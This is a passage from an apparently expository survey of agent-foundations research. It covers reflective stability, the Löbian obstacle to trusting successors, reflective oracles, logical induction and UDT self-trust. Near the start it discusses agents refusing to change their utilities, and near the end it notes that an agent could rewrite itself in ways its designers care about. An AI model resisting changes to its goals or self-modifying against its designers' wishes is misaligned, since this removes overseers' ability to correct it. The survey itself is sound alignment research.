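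The same is true of priors, the credences an agent has before it gets any evidence. An agent that conditionalizes expects its own prior, updated on what it learns, to guide its choices better than a different prior would. In the counterfactual mugging, an agent whose prior assigns heads a probability of 0.5 will pay, and one whose prior assigns it 0.005 will refuse. Each would build a successor with its own prior, and if they disagree about how the coin is weighted, neither can discover a mistake in its prior by asking whether it approves of itself. The most familiar case is utilities. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees that he would then kill them, and the agent that wants only paperclips would refuse a pill that made it want anything else.

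Arbital's entry concludes that a self-improving AI system will tend to correct its errors about physics, because they get in the way of its aims. It won't correct a bad prior or decision rule in the same way if it judges every correction by that prior or rule. A reader of the entry proposes building systems that defer to what people would decide about priors and decision rules after reflection. Another participant replies that a system might learn a simple theory that matches people's judgments in training, then apply it to strange cases where they would have rejected it.

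## Trusting successors, and self-models that stay consistent

The agents in the previous section could work out what a new rule would do in each problem they expected to face. Someone who builds a successor usually can't do this. A weak chess player can write a program that plays far better than she does, but she can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play just as well. If she trusts the program, it is because she trusts how it chooses moves.

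A theory of trust has to allow for an agent that can't foresee what its successor will do, and so has to rely on general facts about how the successor reasons. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this the Vingean principle and credits it to Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Such reasoning is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The successor may be a new machine, a rewritten program, or the same agent tomorrow, when it will have thought of new things.

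Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties tiles if agents with those properties never prefer to change them, so the properties repeat from one agent to the next like tiles on a floor. Tiling is slightly weaker than reflective stability, because an agent whose properties tile may still be indifferent to some changes.

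### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) looks for agents that would approve building very similar agents. The simplest design has a goal G and acts only if it can prove, in PA, that the act will achieve G. Suppose such an agent is deciding whether to build a successor with the same goal, rule and proof system, and knows that the successor will find some act it can take. The agent would like to argue as follows.

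1. The successor will take an act only if PA proves that the act achieves G.
2. Whatever PA proves is true.
3. So whatever act the successor takes will achieve G.
4. So building the successor will achieve G.

The agent can prove the first step by reading the successor's code, but it can't prove the second. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if PA proves P, then P" only for sentences P that it proves anyway. To accept the successor's proof that some act achieves G, the agent would first have to prove the same thing itself. It would have to do this for every act the successor might take, which means doing all the successor's reasoning in advance.

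The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let PA+1 be PA with the added assumption that whatever PA proves is true. An agent that uses PA+1 can complete the argument for a successor that uses PA, but Löb's theorem applies to PA+1 as well, so the agent can't complete it for a successor that uses PA+1. An agent that starts with PA+3 can build one with PA+2, which can build one with PA+1, which can build one with PA. The agent with PA can't approve any successor whose system is at least as strong as PA.

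The agent's aims don't support this preference for weaker successors. Suppose an agent with PA+1 has to choose between a successor with PA+1 and one with PA, and that the successor will unexpectedly come to the troll's bridge, which is safe if PA is consistent. The successor with PA+1 could prove that crossing was safe and would gain 10, while the one with PA couldn't prove this and would stay on the bank. Both successors want what the agent wants, but the agent can approve only the one with PA, even though it has no evidence against the other. It couldn't approve of its own program running for another day either.

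### Trusting a successor for one step less

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered partial solutions, including parametric polymorphism, which is due to Benja Fallenstein. It adds to the agent's theory a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, zero or more, and the assumption that if κ is above zero, whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. An agent can therefore trust a successor with exactly the same theory, but for one step fewer.

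This is enough for some goals. Suppose the goal is to avoid any disaster for the next κ steps. The successor will start work one step from now, and will act only if it has a proof that its act prevents disaster for the κ steps after it starts. The agent can infer that the act prevents disaster for κ − 1 of those steps. If the agent can also show that nothing will go wrong during the first step, the total is κ steps, so it can approve the successor. That successor can approve another like itself in the same way, and this can continue indefinitely.

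This approach works less well for other goals. Suppose the goal is that someone presses a button within the next κ steps. Since κ could be zero, the agent can only prove that the goal will be achieved if it presses the button now, even if it would be wiser to wait until tomorrow. But complete trust in successors would be dangerous too. An agent that was sure its successor would press the button could leave the job to it, and the successor could do the same, and so on forever. The shrinking κ prevents this procrastination paradox, but it also prevents sensible delays, and κ doesn't measure anything in the agent's actual situation.

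### Which assumptions about knowledge cause the collapse

Logicians who study knowledge and belief had been using systems with the same weakness. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) identifies four assumptions that together yield Löb's theorem for an agent's knowledge.

1. The agent can consider sentences about its own knowledge of those very sentences, such as "if I know this sentence, then 1 + 1 = 2".
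2. If it knows P, and knows that P implies Q, it knows Q (distribution).
3. If it knows P, it knows that it knows P (positive introspection).
4. It knows everything that the logic proves (necessitation).

Applied to knowledge, Löb's theorem implies that an agent who knows "if I know P, then P" also knows P. Standard logics of knowledge include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. By necessitation, the agent knows this axiom, so it knows "if I know P, then P" for every P. It therefore knows every P, including false ones.

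The corresponding assumptions for belief lead to a similar collapse if the agent never believes a contradiction. The sentence "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is then true, because the agent does not believe that 0 = 1. Since the logic proves this sentence, the agent believes it, and by Löb's theorem it also believes that 0 = 1.

Ahrenbach finds that S5 and KD45, the most widely used logics of knowledge and of belief, both collapse, as does the logic Jaakko Hintikka proposed in the 1960s. Positive introspection isn't listed among S5's axioms, but it follows from them, since they include negative introspection (an agent who doesn't know P knows that she doesn't). One could keep these logics by banning self-referential sentences, but Ahrenbach objects that people understand such sentences and that game theorists need them to define common knowledge, roughly "P is true, and everybody knows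 this sentence".

He gives up both positive and negative introspection, so his agents can know something without knowing that they know it. He replaces introspection with a condition he calls Reasonable Belief, under which an agent believes P only if she doesn't believe that she fails to know P. A stronger condition, under which an agent who believes P also believes that she knows P, would restore introspection and cause the collapse again. He thinks little is lost by rejecting the stronger condition, since a cautious person wouldn't think that all her beliefs amounted to knowledge.

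Ahrenbach could instead have given up the axiom that knowledge is true. The agent would then resemble PA, in that it could trust each particular thing it had proved without trusting its proofs in general. He thinks this would go against the whole history of Western philosophy, and leaves it for others to explore.

But dropping introspection doesn't protect his logic of knowledge from paradox. Let S be the sentence "the agent does not know S". If she knew S, it would be true, and so she wouldn't know it. So she doesn't know S, which is S itself. The logic therefore proves S, and by necessitation she knows it, which is a contradiction. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this argument in 1960 as the paradox of the knower. It requires only self-reference, necessitation and the principle that whatever is known is true, all of which Ahrenbach keeps. His models show that Löb's theorem doesn't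 follow from his axioms, but they contain no sentence like S.

The argument doesn't affect his logic of belief, because beliefs can be false. But the logic of knowledge is the useful one for an agent that has to approve a successor. In that logic, the agent provably knows that whatever it knows is true, which the logic of belief can't guarantee for beliefs. The failed argument needed this kind of assurance at its second step.

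### Reflective oracles

An agent could assign probabilities to claims about its own reasoning instead of proving them. The difficulty is finding probabilities that remain correct when the agent, or another like it, acts on them.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from a game called Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins a dollar if they don't. Suppose both players are ordinary deterministic programs that can read each other's code and predict each other correctly. If the first is going to choose heads, the second will foresee this and choose tails, but the first will foresee that and choose tails too. No pair of choices is consistent with both players predicting correctly, and if each program tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes. Giving the players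 a halting oracle doesn't help, because they can use it to predict ordinary programs but not programs that use the same oracle.

Their remedy is an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A question to it consists of a machine M, which always stops and returns 0 or 1, and a number *p*. It asks whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than *p*. M may toss coins, and it may put questions to the same oracle. The oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every such question:

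- if M returns 1 with probability above *p*, the oracle answers 1;
- if M returns 1 with probability below *p*, the oracle answers 0;
- if the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, with any probabilities.

The third rule prevents the liar's paradox. Consider a machine that queries the oracle on whether the machine itself will return 1 with a probability above 0.5, and then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the machine would always return 0, and vice versa, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers 1 half the time, the machine returns 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, and in that case the oracle may give either answer with any probability. If the query used 0.8 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with a probability of 0.2, so that the machine returned 1 with a probability of 0.8.

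Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle follows the rules for all questions at once. The proof uses a generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires that the permitted answers never jump straight from 0 to 1. The rules meet this requirement because they let the oracle randomize at the borderline.

### Agents that use a reflective oracle

These agents follow CDT. To choose between acts 0 and 1, an agent describes a machine E that returns 1 with probability

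[U(act 1) − U(act 0) + 1] / 2

where utilities run from 0 to 1. It asks the oracle whether E returns 1 with a probability above 1/2, and does whatever the oracle answers. If act 0 pays $20 and act 1 pays $15, and a dollar is worth 0.05, the utilities are 1 and 0.75. E returns 1 with probability 0.375, the oracle answers 0, and the agent takes the $20.

The situation that E simulates can include other agents that use the same oracle. In Matching Pennies, let *s* be the probability that the first player chooses heads and *t* the probability that the second does. The first player's machine returns 1 with probability *t*, and the second's with probability 1 − *s*. If *t* were above 1/2, the first player would certainly choose heads, so 1 − *s* would be 0 and the second would certainly choose tails, which contradicts the assumption. If *t* were below 1/2, the same reasoning with heads and tails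 exchanged also gives a contradiction. So *t* and *s* must both be 1/2.

This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player could do better by changing only her own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows its rules for the agents' questions. Here the players are part of the environment, whereas game theorists usually have to list them separately from the rest of the world. The randomness in the players' strategies comes from the oracle.

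The result also applies to Death in Damascus if the journey is free and Death is the first player, who wants to match. He and the traveller would each pick a city at random, and he would find her half the time. The oracle therefore gives her a consistent forecast of herself, but only because Death is no longer a reliable predictor. The oracle doesn't change CDT's advice either. Two copies of an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma both defect, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

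Many games have more than one equilibrium, and the theory doesn't determine which one occurs. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each gets 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. Each driver's machine returns 1 (for "left") with the probability that the other driver keeps left. Three kinds of oracle satisfy the rules.

| Oracle's answers to both drivers | What happens | Average payoff |
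|---|---|---|
| Always "left" | Both keep left | 1 |
| Always "right" | Both keep right | 1 |
| Each answer half the time, independently | They clash half the time | 0.5 |

Every equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that produces it. The drivers know themselves perfectly in all three equilibria, including the one where they often crash. Neither driver can use this knowledge to reach a better equilibrium, because each is already doing as well as it can given what the other will do.

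A reflective oracle is also impossible to build. Suppose an ordinary program could do its job. Then one could write a machine that estimates, to within 0.1, the probability that the program answers 1 when asked whether this machine returns 1 with a probability above 0.5. The machine returns 0 if its estimate is at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise. If it returns 0, the program should always answer 0, but the estimate implies that it answers 1 at least 40% of the time. If it returns 1, the program should always answer 1, but the estimate implies that it does so at most 60% of the time. With a real oracle, the machine could only estimate the probability by sampling answers, and because a sample can be misleading, some probability can be consistent with the machine's behavior. The task is easier for a limited set of questions. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn a suitable finite set into a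 game, so that any method for finding the game's equilibrium also finds the oracle's answers.

They suggested that such an oracle could support a predictor that is part of the environment it predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops an oracle for this purpose. Its agents start with a mixture of hypotheses about the whole universe and learn by conditionalizing. Some hypotheses have to describe universes that contain agents of the same kind, because otherwise an agent would rule out the truth about itself from the start. The oracle therefore has to answer questions about a mixture of machines that can themselves consult the oracle about that mixture. The paper proves that such oracles exist, although it isn't obvious that anything could answer these questions consistently. An agent that used one would have credences about its own acts, which Levi thought a deliberating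 agent could not have.

### Logical induction

An agent that runs on a computer needs a different method, because it won't have worked out all the consequences of what it knows, and ordinary probability theory assumes that it has. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so a coherent agent that is certain of arithmetic must also be certain that the digit is a 7. A real agent that hasn't calculated the digit should give this a probability of about 10%.

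*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a program, called a logical inductor, that can do this. Each day it sets prices between $0 and $1 for shares in various sentences, and a share is worth $1 if its sentence is true. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover settles more and more sentences. The prices must not allow any trader that a reasonably fast program could run to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This condition is weaker than the usual ban on Dutch books, which would require the agent to know every logical truth that a bookie might know. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable method can meet it.

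The inductor therefore learns to trust a reliable source before it can check the source's claims. Suppose a fast program produces a list of true mathematical statements, one a day, whose proofs are very long. If their prices stayed low, a trader could keep profiting by buying them and waiting for the proofs, so in the long run the *n*th statement has a price near $1 by day *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose conjectures were often proved long after he announced them. Hardy's trust is also a good example of Vingean reflection, because he could believe a conjecture he had not foreseen and could not prove.

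### A sentence about its own price

The inductor can set prices for sentences about its own prices, and the self-knowledge theorem shows that, in the long run, it is almost always right about them. If today's price for a sentence is clearly between 0.6 and 0.7, the sentence "today's price is between 0.6 and 0.7" has a price near 1, and if today's price is clearly outside that range, it has a price near 0. The inductor may be unsure within a margin at each end of the range, but this margin can shrink towards zero over time. The theorem applies to any series of sentences and ranges that a fast program can list.

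We can test this with a liar-type sentence. For each day, let X be the sentence "today's price for X is below 0.8". If the price is 0.7, X is true, and a trader can buy a share worth $1 for $0.70. If the price is 0.9, X is false, and a trader can sell a worthless share for $0.90. Both traders would get rich if such prices kept occurring, so the prices of these sentences must approach 0.8.

At a price of 0.799, X is still true, so a share in it is a bargain. The traders can't take full advantage, because the amount a trader buys has to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at 0.799 must also buy almost as much at 0.801, where X is false. In effect, the last few decimal places of the price determine whether X is true, and no trader can respond to those precisely. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a woman whose friend can scan her brain and read off her exact credences. The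 friend asks how confident she is that tomorrow at ten her credence in this claim will be below 80%. Becoming sure that the claim is true would make it false, and becoming sure that it is false would make it true. Her credence ends up so close to 80% that she can't tell which side of 80% the scan will show, and she thinks the scan is about 80% likely to show that the claim is true.

She is in the same position as the commuter who is late whenever she expects to be on time, but she can settle on a belief that doesn't undermine itself. The oracle avoided the contradiction by answering at random on the borderline, whereas the inductor remains uncertain about exactly where on the borderline it is. The inductor's method has the advantage that an ordinary program can carry it out.

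### Self-trust and Reflection

Two theorems about how the inductor predicts its own future prices resemble Reflection. The first is that, in the long run, today's price for a sentence is about equal to the price the inductor expects it to have on a given later day. This corresponds to the rule that an agent's present credence should be the average of its possible later credences.

An agent could satisfy that rule without trusting itself at all. In the coin example from Dorst and colleagues, the later self always leans the wrong way, but its possible credences of 0.2 and 0.8 still average 0.5, which is the present credence. Self-trust ought to exclude this. The natural way to state it is

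Cr(P | later credence in P is above *p*) ≥ *p*

which means that if the agent learned it would later be more than 80% confident of P, it would be at least 80% confident now. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a good reasoner shouldn't obey this for every sentence. Let Y be "my later credence in Y will be below 0.8". On the supposition that the later credence will be above 0.8, Y is false, so the present credence in Y should be near 0.

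Their self-trust theorem replaces the condition that the later price is above *p* with a weight on each possible later price. The weight is 0 at *p* and below, rises steadily to 1 over a short distance, and stays at 1. According to the theorem, the inductor's weighted probability for P is, in the long run, at least about *p*.

Y shows how this works. Suppose the later price of Y will be 0.799, with probability 0.8, or 0.801, with probability 0.2. Let *p* be 0.78 and let the weight rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.05. The two prices then have weights of 0.38 and 0.42. Y is true only at the first price, so its weighted probability is

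(0.8 × 0.38) / (0.8 × 0.38 + 0.2 × 0.42) ≈ 0.784

which is above 0.78, as the theorem requires. The blurred condition tells the inductor that its later price will be about 0.8, but it hardly distinguishes 0.799 from 0.801, and so reveals almost nothing about whether Y is true.

Exact Reflection fails here for a different reason than in Briggs's cases. The later self hasn't been drugged or lost its memory, and it reasons as well as anyone could. The present self does better only because it supposes an exact value for the later self's credence, and the later self doesn't know that value. Distorted Reflection still holds, as it must. At a later credence of 0.801, the expected error is 0.801, so the corrected credence is 0. New Reflection gives the same answer, because a later self that learned its credence was 0.801 would also conclude that Y was false. The self-trust theorem is more useful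 than either principle for an agent that has only a rough idea of its later opinions.

The theorem covers only the prices that the inductor's program would calculate, not what happens if the computer overheats or a rival rewrites the program. An agent worried about such failures still needs to estimate its error, as Briggs recommends. The inductor also escapes the Löbian obstacle only by trusting that its later beliefs will be about right, not by proving that they will be true.

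### What a limit doesn't guarantee

All these theorems describe what happens eventually. *Logical Induction* (2016), a longer account of the same method, explains that the inductor's prices will come within any given distance of the right ones after some day N, but that nothing limits how late N may be. An agent that has to choose on day 1,000 can't tell from these theorems whether its beliefs about itself are reliable yet.

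Even an inductor with the right probabilities can look unreliable for a very long time. *Logical Induction* describes sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, each group entirely true or entirely false depending on a digit of π that nobody can feasibly calculate. A probability of 0.5 for each sentence is reasonable. But if a group of a billion turns out to be true, the inductor will have assigned 0.5 to a billion true sentences, and an observer judging it by its record would think it a terrible forecaster.

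Garrabrant and colleagues add that their program wastes computing power and makes no decisions, not even about which questions to think about first. They also say it is unclear whether the program has sensible beliefs about logically impossible things, which it would need to evaluate acts it can prove it won't take.

### Successors without proofs

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would approve of their successors. Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that such agents would do so if they follow UDT.

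In the first proof, the agent chooses a whole policy in advance, and a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that includes rewriting the agent's program, another policy produces the same behaviour without rewriting and is worth just as much, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. But this agent has already decided what to do in every situation it could meet, so it has no later choices that it needs to trust. Demski and colleagues consider the result unsatisfying for that reason, and unrealistic because no powerful agent could plan everything in one calculation.

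An earlier version of UDT can fail to cooperate with itself because it chooses its response to each situation separately, while still unsure how it will respond to others. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability *q* to having pressed red the first time, pressing red now is worth $5*q* and pressing green is worth $10(1 − *q*). Red looks better whenever *q* is above two-thirds. An agent that expects red strongly enough therefore presses it both times and gets $5 instead of $10, so it would have reason to change its program.

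If problems like this don't arise, Demski and colleagues can prove that the agent leaves its program alone, even though it can't predict its later choices. Suppose the agent considers forcing itself to take a certain action tomorrow.

1. By a fairness assumption, forcing the act is worth the same as only pretending to force it today, given that the agent will take the act tomorrow anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an act today and an act tomorrow.
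3. The agent expects its later choice to be as good as the one in the best combination, though it doesn't know which act that is.
4. So it can do at least as well by leaving tomorrow's choice to its later self.

This is the kind of trust that the Löbian agent lacked. This agent doesn't interfere with its later self because it knows that self will follow the same rule, which is all it knows about it. But the assumptions are strong. Each change to the program can fix only one later response and cannot lead to further changes. The third step also requires the agent to know how valuable its later choice will be, or to overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent is also free to rewrite itself whenever it is indifferent to whether it does so, which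 could matter if it is indifferent to something its designers care about.

The third step seems to need a theory of limited reasoners, and logical induction is the obvious candidate. But it is difficult to combine with UDT. An agent that follows UDT does what it would have committed to at the start, when a logical inductor has done almost no computation and its probabilities can be almost anything.

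Demski and colleagues would like the agent to act on what it has since worked out, unless it has a reason not to. They illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging where heads costs the agent $10 and tails can win it $100. The coin's bias is unknown, but the agent first sees practice tosses that suggest heads is 95% likely. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those tosses, paying is worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, and the agent should refuse. If the predictor considers what the agent would do after each series of tosses it might have seen, the agent should treat the coin as fair and pay. So UDT recommends using the evidence whenever the predictor uses it. Nobody has yet shown how to get the same behaviour for things an agent learns by thinking, partly because it is unclear what should count as an observation.

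One answer is to treat the agent's complete list of prices as its observation. But each day the inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence describing all its later prices would be much longer than any of them. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that also has coherent probabilities for these very long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and a few further conditions would suffice for a more realistic theorem. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption that the agent knows the value of later choices. The agent can misjudge that value, as long as the error averages out to zero over time as it learns. Like the guarantees for logical induction, the resulting guarantee holds only in the long run, so an agent that has to decide early about its successor may still trust it too much or too little.
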